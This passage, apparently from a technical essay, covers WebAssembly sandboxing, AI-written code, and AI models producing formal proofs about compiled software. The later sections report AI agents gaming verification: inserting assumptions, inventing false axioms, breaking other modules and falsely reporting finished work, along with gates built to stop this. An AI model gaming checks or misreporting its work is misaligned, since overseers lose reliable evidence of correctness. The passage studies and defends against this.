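2. It then asks for an address outside its memory, where the host keeps a secret byte.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the byte and uses it to choose one of 256 places in the module's own memory, which it loads into the cache.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the byte.
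5. In a further run, the module times its access to each of the 256 places. The fast one gives the value of the byte.

The soundness theorem remains true because the forbidden read never happens under WebAssembly's definition. Like Necula and Lee's model of the Alpha, that definition leaves out caches and speculative execution.

Chrome responded by putting different websites in separate processes, so that one site's secrets are not in another's address space. This brings back the separation that software fault isolation was meant to avoid. Ben Titzer, one of WebAssembly's designers, and colleagues at Google concluded in 2019 that on such hardware a language's own checks cannot protect secrets from other code in the same process.

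Cloud companies that run thousands of customers' modules would rather not start a process for each. Cranelift adds an instruction after a bounds check that replaces the address with a harmless one if the check fails, even when the processor mispredicts the result. Swivel, a compiler that Shravan Narayan and colleagues presented in 2021, goes further by dividing the machine code into straight-line blocks and confining the memory accesses within each, so that a misprediction leads only to another confined block. It has a software-only design for existing processors and another that relies on security features of Intel's 11th-generation chips. Across both designs, versions that made attacks unlikely through randomization slowed standard test programs by at most 10.3 percent, while versions designed to rule the attacks out slowed them by between 3.3 and 240 percent, depending on the program and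 the processor.

### Damage within the rules

The sandbox does not protect a module from its own bugs. In 2020 Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed that some old attacks on C programs work better in WebAssembly than in native code. A C compiler targeting WebAssembly puts much of the program's stack data in linear memory, alongside its constants and other data. Native programs keep constants in read-only memory and usually load at unpredictable addresses. Linear memory had neither protection, so an attacker who overran a buffer could overwrite a constant at a known address.

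Lehmann and colleagues demonstrated this with a web page that converted images using an old, faulty version of a PNG library. A malicious image overwrote text that the page later inserted into its own HTML, which let the attacker run JavaScript on the page. In another demonstration, corrupted data made a module on a server call a different function from the one its author intended. WebAssembly checks the type of a function called this way, but many functions have the same type, including, in this case, an import that executed commands.

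Each module stayed within its linear memory and its imports, so the engine did not stop it. The harm depended on which functions the host supplied and what it did with the module's output. If an import can execute any command, a bug in the module can compromise the host. For a module that only resizes pictures, the host can supply no imports and check the returned image.

### Why WebAssembly spread

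Unlike Portable Native Client, WebAssembly was a joint project of the four major browser makers from the start. The W3C, the web's main standards body, made it an official standard in December 2019 (W3C, 2019).

Browser makers could also reuse the optimizing compilers they had built for JavaScript, as V8, Firefox's SpiderMonkey and Safari's JavaScriptCore did. On a set of numerical programs, Haas and colleagues found WebAssembly 33.7 percent faster than asm.js on average. Seven of the programs ran within 10 percent of native speed, and nearly all took less than twice as long as native code.

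WebAssembly required little extra work from programmers. Haas and colleagues argued that typed assembly language and proof-carrying code placed a severe burden on compilers, which had to preserve complicated types through every optimization. A WebAssembly compiler only has to produce nested blocks and four types of value. The same policy applies to every module, so producers and consumers don't need to negotiate one. However, WebAssembly's guarantee is weaker, and its trusted computing base includes a large compiler.

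Fastly and Cloudflare then adopted WebAssembly to separate customers' programs on their servers, and Mozilla used it to confine C libraries within Firefox.

### A container for AI-written code

An application that runs programs written by a language model is a code consumer with an unpredictable producer. In December 2024 Nvidia's security researchers recommended running model-written Python in the user's browser instead of on the application's server, using Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. If someone tricks the model into writing a harmful program, it runs in the browser's sandbox on the user's machine, away from the server's files and passwords. In 2025 LangChain, which makes tools for AI agents, released a package that runs Pyodide inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime that denies programs access to files and the network unless the user allows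 it.

In such systems, the WebAssembly module is the interpreter, and the model's program is only data in its memory, so validation does not check that program. What the program can do depends on the interpreter's imports, and Pyodide deliberately lets Python code call JavaScript. A browser confines that JavaScript, but on a server it may be able to start other programs. In December 2025 the developers of n8n, a tool for automating tasks that often involve AI models, disclosed that users who could edit a workflow could escape from its Pyodide sandbox and run commands on the server. Deno's restrictions matter because they also limit the JavaScript around the interpreter.

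Microsoft's Wassette, released in August 2025, runs tools for AI agents as WebAssembly modules in Wasmtime. An agent can fetch these tools and call them, for example to look up the weather or edit a file. A tool starts without access to files, the network or the host's settings, and the user grants it access to particular directories or internet addresses. Many other agent tools run as ordinary programs with all the user's rights, as ActiveX controls did.

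WebAssembly suits small tools better than agents that write and test whole applications. Such an agent typically needs a command line, compilers and packages built for Linux, so operators often give it a container or a virtual machine instead. Permissions can be too coarse even for a small tool. If a user lets a tool read a folder of invoices and contact an accounting service, it can send that service every file in the folder, including any unrelated to the task.

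## AI models as proof writers, 2024 to 2026

A sandbox limits the damage a model's program can do, but anyone who wants to run the program outside one needs evidence that it is safe. In 2024 Parnian Kamran, Premkumar Devanbu and Caleb Stanford returned to Necula and Lee's idea and proposed proof-carrying code completions. The user chooses a safety property, and the model must supply a proof of it along with the completed code. Few programmers can write formal specifications, so their tool attaches a precondition to every dangerous call. For example, a call that opens a file might require a proof that the path does not contain "..", which could lead out of the permitted directory. The prototype used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove such conditions automatically. The model has to write code that the verifier can prove safe, often by adding hints such as loop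 invariants.

Finding proofs had always been the expensive part of verifying software. The seL4 operating-system kernel, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009, has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of C. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would make such proofs vastly cheaper. If a model makes up a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would therefore rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review the code.

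A researcher writing for the security firm zkSecurity already uses AI agents to write RISC-V assembly code together with a Lean proof that it is correct, without a compiler. The code is for virtual machines that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. If a program goes wrong there, the public record is mostly meaningless-looking numbers, and it may be impossible to work out what happened. The researcher took the method from a 2013 paper about writing assembly code in Coq, but had earlier been put off by the work of writing the proofs by hand.

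However, most important software already exists and was written without a proof. In the autumn of 2026, two large projects used AI models to prove properties of such software in its compiled form.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software.

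A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions. The testing service runs it on huge numbers of generated inputs and records any that cause a crash. The generated inputs are only a tiny share of the possible ones. There are 2⁶⁴ inputs of eight bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

A proof can cover all of them. The fuzz test already contains much of the specification, because its author has decided which functions to call, in what order and with what settings. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers converted the tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude wrote the proofs for the Rocq proof assistant. In outline, each theorem states:

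for every byte string *s* shorter than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally when its input is *s*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved normal exit for 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call into the libraries. A normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (an assertion is a check that a program makes on its own data).

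Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. A fuzz test for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that the output equals the original. If this assertion never fails, the library correctly recovers every input below the size limit, at least with the settings the test uses.

A failed attempt at a proof can lead to a bug. Suppose that a test program handles an input of *size* bytes as follows:

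1. If *size* is 0, exit.
2. Read the first byte and call its value *n*.
3. If *n* > *size*, exit.
4. Read the byte at position *n*, counting from 0.

The last byte is at position *size* − 1, so step 4 is safe only if *n* < *size*. Step 3 ensures only that *n* ≤ *size*, so the prover cannot rule out *n* = *size*. An input with *n* = *size* triggers the bug, for example five bytes of which the first is 5. If the programmer changes > to ≥ in step 3, the proof succeeds for inputs of every length.

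OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and others were logic errors.

### Invariants that the compilers could not find

The proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions has about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

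Touchstone, the certifying compiler of 1998, could not find the invariants it needed to remove every bounds check from gzip's decompression routine. Such a routine uses bits from the compressed file to select an entry in a table, and the entry may tell it where to look next. To prove the next read safe, one needs an invariant about the whole table, for example

for every *k* from 0 to the last entry, 0 ≤ next(*k*) < size of the table

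The prover then has to show that the code that builds the table makes this true for any input, including a maliciously constructed one.

Claude has since proved a stronger kind of property for a program of the same type. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, which uses the same compression method as gzip, conforms to RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. One example does not show that invariants are easy in general, but the 239 no-crash proofs required invariants for many kinds of libraries written without proofs in mind.

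The model also wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python. It used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that the interpreter runs programs the way CPython, the standard interpreter, does. Because CPython is a large C program, somebody first had to write a formal specification of its behavior. The proof relies on that specification matching CPython, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining differences, at most about 850, were known edge cases.

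### The limits of the no-crash proofs

Each theorem covers only what its fuzz test does. If the test never calls one of the library's functions, the theorem can hold even if that function has a bug. The theorems also don't cover bugs that appear only above the size limit. For example, a 32-bit counter of input bytes wraps around to zero only after 4 gigabytes. The model of the machine leaves out multiple threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware, so the guarantee does not cover attacks like rowhammer.

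A more practical limitation is that the researchers compiled the libraries for RISC-V processors and linked them with musl, a small version of the standard C library. They acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc, the larger C library in most Linux systems. A bug in the C source usually affects every version, so the fixes help all users, but the absence of bugs in the RISC-V version does not carry over as easily. An x86 compiler may make a mistake that the RISC-V compiler does not, and many libraries include hand-written x86 assembly that a RISC-V build leaves out. The project has so far given most users better-tested source code, but not a guarantee about the program they run.

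### Signal's encryption in machine code

A program can run without crashing and still reveal its user's messages, and such leaks are harder to rule out than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's system of the same name to libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. They proved that the compiled code has several of the protocol's security properties.

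When two people start a conversation, their phones first carry out a handshake called PQXDH, which gives them a shared secret. It combines an established method with one designed to resist quantum computers. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys. In simplified form, one part of it takes the current key *k* and a one-way function *H*, and computes

message key = *H*(*k*, 1)

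next key = *H*(*k*, 2)

The phone encrypts one message with the message key and then deletes both that key and *k*. A thief who copies the phone's current key cannot run *H* backwards to recover the earlier ones, so old messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The thief could still compute later keys, so the phones regularly mix in fresh random secrets, after which the stolen key is useless. This second property is called post-compromise security. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, along with authentication and the secrecy of the handshake.

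Cryptographers had long proved such theorems about mathematical descriptions of protocols. Those proofs would still hold if a programmer forgot to delete *k*, even though the phone would then lack forward secrecy. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

They used two kinds of proof, symbolic and computational. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so an attacker who intercepts a message can read it only by obtaining the key. They are good for finding mistakes in the order and content of messages. Computational proofs let the attacker run any algorithm for a limited time and put an upper limit on its chance of success. They are closer to reality but harder to write, and they still assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

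### How AlphaProof Code works

Human experts first work with an AI agent to write the specification in Lean. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the experts decide what the system has to prove, and that Signal employees commented on the method.

The specification needs a definition of what the machine code does. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set found in most phones. The model defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. For example, `add w0, w1, w2` adds the lower halves of registers 1 and 2, discards any carry beyond 32 bits, and clears the upper half of register 0. A model that treated this as ordinary addition would miss the last two effects, and similar mistakes led to the sandbox escapes in Wasmtime.

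A team of prover agents, running on a version of Google's Gemini model, then looks for proofs without human help. The agents may use any strategy, because nobody has to trust them. A gatekeeper accepts their work only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification. Agents therefore cannot substitute an easier theorem, just as producers could not supply their own verification condition to Necula and Lee's kernel.

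To test the system, the researchers took an isolated copy of the code and restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had not searched long enough. The proofs are also some evidence that the specification is not empty, since real mistakes violated it. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

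EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs do not cover all of libsignal. They concern a harness, a small program that calls the library to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. They do not cover group chats or the rest of the app, so a flaw that displayed messages on a locked screen would not contradict the theorem.

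Published figures for the length of the proofs differ. The page description of *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million lines", while the technical report by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives about 6.5 million. Schock's article, published on the same day, gives more than six million. The technical report's figure is the better one to use because it is more precise and the report accompanies the published proofs. The smaller figure may count only part of the work or come from an earlier draft.

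The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, which is 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs. Schock reports that the whole process took four weeks and that humans had to review only about 1 percent of the code. DeepMind compares the work with projects that took teams of experts years.

### Modelling an ordinary Linux computer

The security companies Zellic and V12 have begun to extend such proofs to x86 processors with glibc, the combination that Anthropic and Theorem left out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of one program of this kind, from when Linux loads it, through glibc's setup, memory allocation, input and output, until it exits. The project had started only six weeks before the announcement and used AI models guided by human experts.

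Leip argues that proving properties of the binary makes the proofs longer but the trusted part smaller. The compiler no longer has to be trusted, and the meaning of machine instructions is simpler to define than that of a full programming language. A single model of the machine instructions also works for programs written in many languages.

The difficulty is how much code an ordinary program runs. Before it reaches the programmer's own code, a simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. Glibc also selects optimized routines to suit the processor. Its startup code compares two strings, which musl on RISC-V does in 14 instructions. The routine glibc selected on Zellic's test machine has 316, including 45 jumps and 12 places where it can return. The agents had to prove how this routine behaves before they could prove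 anything about the program itself.

The theorem holds only if the processor is the same model as in Zellic's test machine, the kernel never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program must also be single-threaded and include its own copy of glibc, although most Linux programs share one. The theorem allows the program to crash during startup, as long as it does nothing forbidden first, but every run that reaches the programmer's code must end in the specified way. Zellic calls the work a research preview, and it is still far from covering the programs on a typical server.

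### Producing millions of lines

Nobody could write proofs of this length by hand, and AI agents also had trouble at first. Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 2026, and Anthropic described the process in detail. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped cooperating effectively.

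They succeeded with a shared platform called Prove2Me. It keeps a graph linking each theorem statement to those it depends on, and the agents use the graph to choose what to prove next. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean has less to process. Each statement also has a plain-English description so that agents can find and reuse one another's results.

With this arrangement, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving about 30,000 intermediate theorems. They used about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or roughly 460 per line of the finished proof. A line of Lean is usually much shorter than that, so most of the output was probably reasoning and failed attempts. Proofs about programs may need more or fewer tokens per line, because machine code is repetitive but every detail of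 it matters.

### How the cost has changed

These projects keep the structure that Necula and Lee proposed in 1996, in which an untrusted prover supplies a proof about the machine code and a fixed checker verifies it. The proofs start from a description of the processor, as in Appel's foundational version, but they are much longer.

| Work | Program | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Necula and Lee's filters, 1996 | 8 to 47 instructions | about 3 times the code |
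| Touchstone, 1998 | eight small C programs | 2.5 times the code |
| SpecialJ, 2000 | compiled Java | 10 to 40% of the code |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 18,000 instructions, in one example | 600,000 lines |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | Signal harness | about 6.5 million lines |

A RISC-V instruction takes up at most four bytes, so 18,000 of them take up at most 72 kilobytes. If a line of Rocq averages 40 characters, the proof takes up about 24 megabytes, more than 300 times as much as the code. Relative to program size, the proof is about a hundred times as long as those for the packet filters. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new proofs because they establish more. Touchstone and SpecialJ handled type-safe languages, while the libraries in OSS-Fuzz are largely ordinary C and C++. Some of the length is also waste. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 7 percent of the lines,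 excluding boilerplate, came from the failed early attempts.

Checking also takes longer than it did for Necula and Lee, whose kernel needed one to three milliseconds per filter and could check a proof whenever a program arrived. The proofs about Signal are more than twice as long as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which takes an ordinary computer hours to compile from source. No phone will check the Signal proofs before opening the app. It makes more sense for someone to check them once for each release and publish the hash of the binary, but then most users have to trust whoever did the checking. A kernel that accepts programs from strangers still needs short certificates. Keel, the proof checker for eBPF, keeps them short because its long AI-written proof is about the checker itself.

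The trusted part has not shrunk as much. AlphaProof Code has about 26,000 trusted lines, excluding Lean's kernel, compared with 2,668 in the foundational checker from Appel's group. Much of the difference is probably unavoidable, because the specification has to define secrecy and authentication as well as safe memory access. At 200 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful code review, one person would need 130 hours to read all 26,000 lines.

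Proofs also have to be updated when the software changes. Even a small change to the source can move instructions and data throughout a binary, and a theorem about the old binary doesn't cover the new one. Agents can adapt a proof more cheaply than people can, and the processor model stays the same. The cost of each update will depend on how many of the intermediate theorems still hold for the new binary, so Zellic's emphasis on reusable proofs is sensible.

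Language models have thus removed much of the labour that limited certifying compilers to type safety, at least for organizations that can afford the computing time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the verification company Runtime Verification in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code at Anthropic. He used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalize a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it did not prove the toolkit correct.

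## How an AI-written proof can be valid and still mislead

In Necula and Lee's system, the consumer decided what each proof had to establish. Today a single AI model often writes the program, the specification and the proof. The checker can then confirm that the program meets its specification, but the user still has to check whether the specification requires the right things.

### Specifications that require too little

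Suppose that a user asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model delivers this:

```
largest(list)
  ensures result >= 0
{ return 0 }
```

The line with `ensures` is the postcondition, which the verifier has to prove. The function always returns 0, and 0 ≥ 0, so the proof is valid. But for the list 5, 3, 7, the function returns 0 instead of 7. An adequate postcondition would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is greater. If the postcondition were "true", the proof would be vacuous, which means valid but establishing nothing useful about the program.

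A valid proof can also mislead if it assumes a condition that nothing can satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the wrong step became provable. In the same way, anyone can prove anything about a program whose precondition no input meets.

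In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the verifier accepts a program, whether a postcondition refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. To study the first two questions, they rebuilt a 2025 system in which a model writes a Dafny program, verifies it and translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each exercise in three collections.

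| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with no postcondition | 94.7% | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Accepted programs with no postcondition that refers to the specification | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, the verifier had proved basic facts, such as that the program terminates, but nothing general about the result. The likely cause is the prompt, which the researchers copied from the original system. Its example has no postcondition, only a list of expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests when the program runs. Most of the programs were correct anyway, and 92.6 percent of those for HumanEval passed its tests. The study shows that a high acceptance rate can be weak evidence of correctness,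 but it does not show that the model was cheating. The last row of the table is also a rough measure, because the check behind it looks only for names. It rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts a named one defined as "true".

For the third question, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which rejects programs that fail this check on names. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48 percent) failed hidden tests on the MBPP-Rust collection, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82 percent) on part of the VeriContest collection. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. On VeriContest, the researchers also tested the specifications directly, for example by running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests (40.7 percent) also passed these checks,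 so correct code often came with a specification that did not match the exercise.

### Assumptions in place of proofs

Verifiers let programmers postpone a difficult part of a proof by stating it as an assumption:

```
last(list)
{ assume length(list) > 0
  return list[length(list) - 1] }
```

The verifier treats the assumed line as a fact and accepts the read as safe. If the list is empty, the program reads position −1. A precondition with the same content would have been harmless, because the verifier would have required a proof of it at every call. An axiom, a statement the whole project may use without proof, is riskier than an assumption in one function because it can affect every proof.

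Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) that an agent writing a cryptographic routine could not prove some of the verifier's conditions, so it added assumptions to bypass them and reported success. He found this during a review and changed the agent's instructions to forbid it. The agent then excluded code from verification in many places instead.

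Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) audited a larger case in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. They removed the proofs from a verified version of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses, leaving 1,178 gaps for an agent to fill. A program enforced the rule against changing the specification, but the rules against adding axioms and breaking other modules were only in the agent's prompt.

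After 52 hours and at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported that it had closed 97.1 percent of the library's proof obligations. The audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. One axiom stated that any bytes are the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere. In 451 rounds of work, the agent never broke the enforced rule but broke the two unenforced ones, and the researchers concluded that rules without enforcement are only suggestions.

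In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so the false axioms did not mean that the proofs were too hard. Every invented axiom that the researchers traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing notes.

They then built a system called CryptoProver, with eight gates that run after each round of the agent's work:

| Gate | Rejects a round if the agent has |
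|---|---|
| Progress | filled no gap in the proof |
| Axioms | added an axiom |
| Specification | changed the specification it is proving |
| Other modules | broken the proof of any module it edited |
| Tools | edited the gates or the verifier's settings |
| History | read source code from the version history, which may contain the original proof |
| Frozen files | edited a file that people have marked as fixed |
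| Bypasses | added a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof |

With the gates in place, Sun and colleagues gave CryptoProver a harder version of the task, in which it also had to write the intermediate specifications. It finished in 11.4 hours for $467. People had supplied all 48 axioms used in the result. They had also fixed the requirements for the library's public functions, and the verifier had to derive those requirements from whatever the agent wrote, so a poor intermediate specification could not weaken the final claim.

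The same model without CryptoProver ran for 7.4 hours, cost $1,117 and ended with a message that the work was finished, although seven errors remained. The gates stop only the failures that their designers anticipated, and this comparison does not isolate their effect, since CryptoProver also gave the model search tools, fresh sessions and an order in which to work.

### Specifications that repeat the mistake

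Suppose that a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and that a model writes this function:

```
delivery(total)
  ensures result = 0 exactly when total > 50
{ if total > 50 then return 0 else return 5 }
```

The proof is valid, but a customer who spends exactly 50 euros is wrongly charged for delivery. The model may have derived the postcondition from the faulty code, or misread the request and based both the code and the postcondition on that misreading. If it also wrote the tests, they may contain the same mistake.

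A reference from outside the project can expose such errors. The agents in Philipp's project wrote nearly all of the roughly 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for verification. SPARK's verifier proved 49,280 conditions about this code, but two serious errors remained.

One error was in FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's encoding routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The error showed up only when Philipp ran the official test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs, for the larger versions.

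The other error was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two sides compute each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the middle two:

correct: hash(*K*, *H*, *X*, session)

agent's version: hash(*K*, *X*, *H*, session)

Here *K* is the shared secret, *H* is a digest of the opening messages and *X* is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the opening exchange succeeded because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated with each other successfully, because both would have computed the same wrong keys.

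Philipp calls the FrodoKEM error a correct proof of a wrong specification. According to his list of results, however, the FrodoKEM and SSH proofs established only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows. Nobody had specified the encoding or the order of the four values. If the agent had written those specifications, they might have contained the same mistakes.

A model can also take its specification from the wrong source. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from several leading models were almost always free of syntax errors but scored only about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

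### Errors in solvers and their checkers

Even a good specification does not help if the checker accepts a false proof. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus translate a program into formulas and ask a solver whether a counterexample exists. If the solver wrongly answers that there is none, the verifier accepts a faulty program. A certificate from the solver guards against this, but the program that checks the certificate may have bugs as well. For example, drat-trim, a checker for SAT solvers' proofs, misread a pair of constraints like these:

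```
8       variable 8 is true
-010    variable 10 is false
```

The two constraints can both hold, but the proof checker drat-trim read 010 as octal, which is 8 in decimal. It therefore treated the constraints as contradictory and accepted a proof that they have no solution.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reported this bug along with soundness defects in two other proof checkers and five solvers. He had used AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, to build a set of verified checkers for solvers' answers. People reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. For almost every type of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers, one in Isabelle and one in Rust, and proved each sound. Once reviewers had approved a specification, software blocked the implementing agents from editing it. A manifest listed everything that users still had to trust.

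The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed to verify 20 programs, which included the Rust checkers themselves. Philipp had designed the certificate format around this code, so the result does not show how well the format would cover other programs.

The agents' own tests passed throughout, but independent reviews and mutation testing found serious faults. In mutation testing, someone makes small deliberate errors in a program to see whether the existing checks detect them.

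| Part of the system | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for translating programs into formulas | six independent reviews | four found errors, including one that let a false proof through the whole system |
| Verified code | 492 altered programs | verification rejected 396, or 80.5% |
| Code that prints the verdict | six altered programs | all six passed verification at first |
| Unverified parser | 18 altered programs | 15 passed the agents' tests, and three of those could have made the system accept a false claim |

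Many of the altered programs that passed verification were harmless, for example because the change affected only untrusted code, but others gave wrong verdicts. One altered checker correctly rejected every bad proof but then printed "verified". Philipp extended the proofs to the code that chooses the verdict, and verification then rejected all the altered versions.

He also planted defects to test the tools that checked the agents' work. Of the 17 defects aimed at these tools, 14 got through, including all seven tests that could never fail. None of the 44 defects aimed at the verified checker and the translation validator got through. The tools now stop all 17, but he fixed them after seeing those examples.

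Certificates do not help if the verifier sends the solver the wrong query. Philipp knew of three bugs in his version of Verus that let it verify a false claim. The solver's answers were correct in each case, so the checkers certified them.

### Soundness bugs in proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean don't rely on a large solver, because a small kernel checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that soundness bugs in the kernel, which let someone prove a contradiction and therefore any statement, are rare but do occur. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a 2026 post on the blog Machine Logic by Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, acknowledges that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

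AI tools helped people find several bugs in Lean within two months. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin discovered in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to do this.

A more serious case followed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within about an hour of his report. The kernel had skipped a check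 on some types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of trees.

Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted Kumar's proof. It did not have the kernel's bug, but according to Lean's notice it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker therefore protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to trigger two different bugs, but less well against someone who has looked for a bug in each checker.

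Lean 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that the testing was OpenAI's and that one of OpenAI's agents used one of the bugs to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. An existing proof is affected only if it triggers one of these bugs, which anyone can check by running the proof through the repaired kernel.

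The software around the kernel has had bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a very short, meaningless proof as correct. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a string. This could affect a proof because Lean can settle some claims by compiling and running a program, which adds the compiler and its libraries to the trusted computing base. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug in which a proof-search command could report success even though the kernel had not checked any theorem.

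Verified programs also depend on unverified code. *Who watches the watchers*, from April 2026, describes tests of a Lean program for ZIP files, which included a verified version of the zlib compression method. The tests found two bugs in code that the zlib proof did not cover. A malformed file could cause a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, and a bug in the code that reads the archive's structure could make the program fail.

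### Checking the proof again

Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user supplies a file with the statement to prove. Comparator processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, and compares the proof's statement with the user's. According to Lean's description, it then checks that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list and that the kernel accepts it. Users can add other kernels. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper works similarly.

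Checking the list of axioms would expose the false proof of Fermat's theorem, because Lean records reliance on compiled code as an axiom. It would not have exposed the Collatz disproof, which exploited a bug in the kernel. To find such bugs, the Lean project runs a public competition between independent checkers, the Kernel Arena, which ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Developers are also building a Lean kernel with a proof that it is sound.

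Axiom audits do not reveal bad definitions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from one group of AI agents because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. For instance, if someone defines "secure" as "true", every program counts as secure, and the proof needs no axioms.

### Can people review the specifications?

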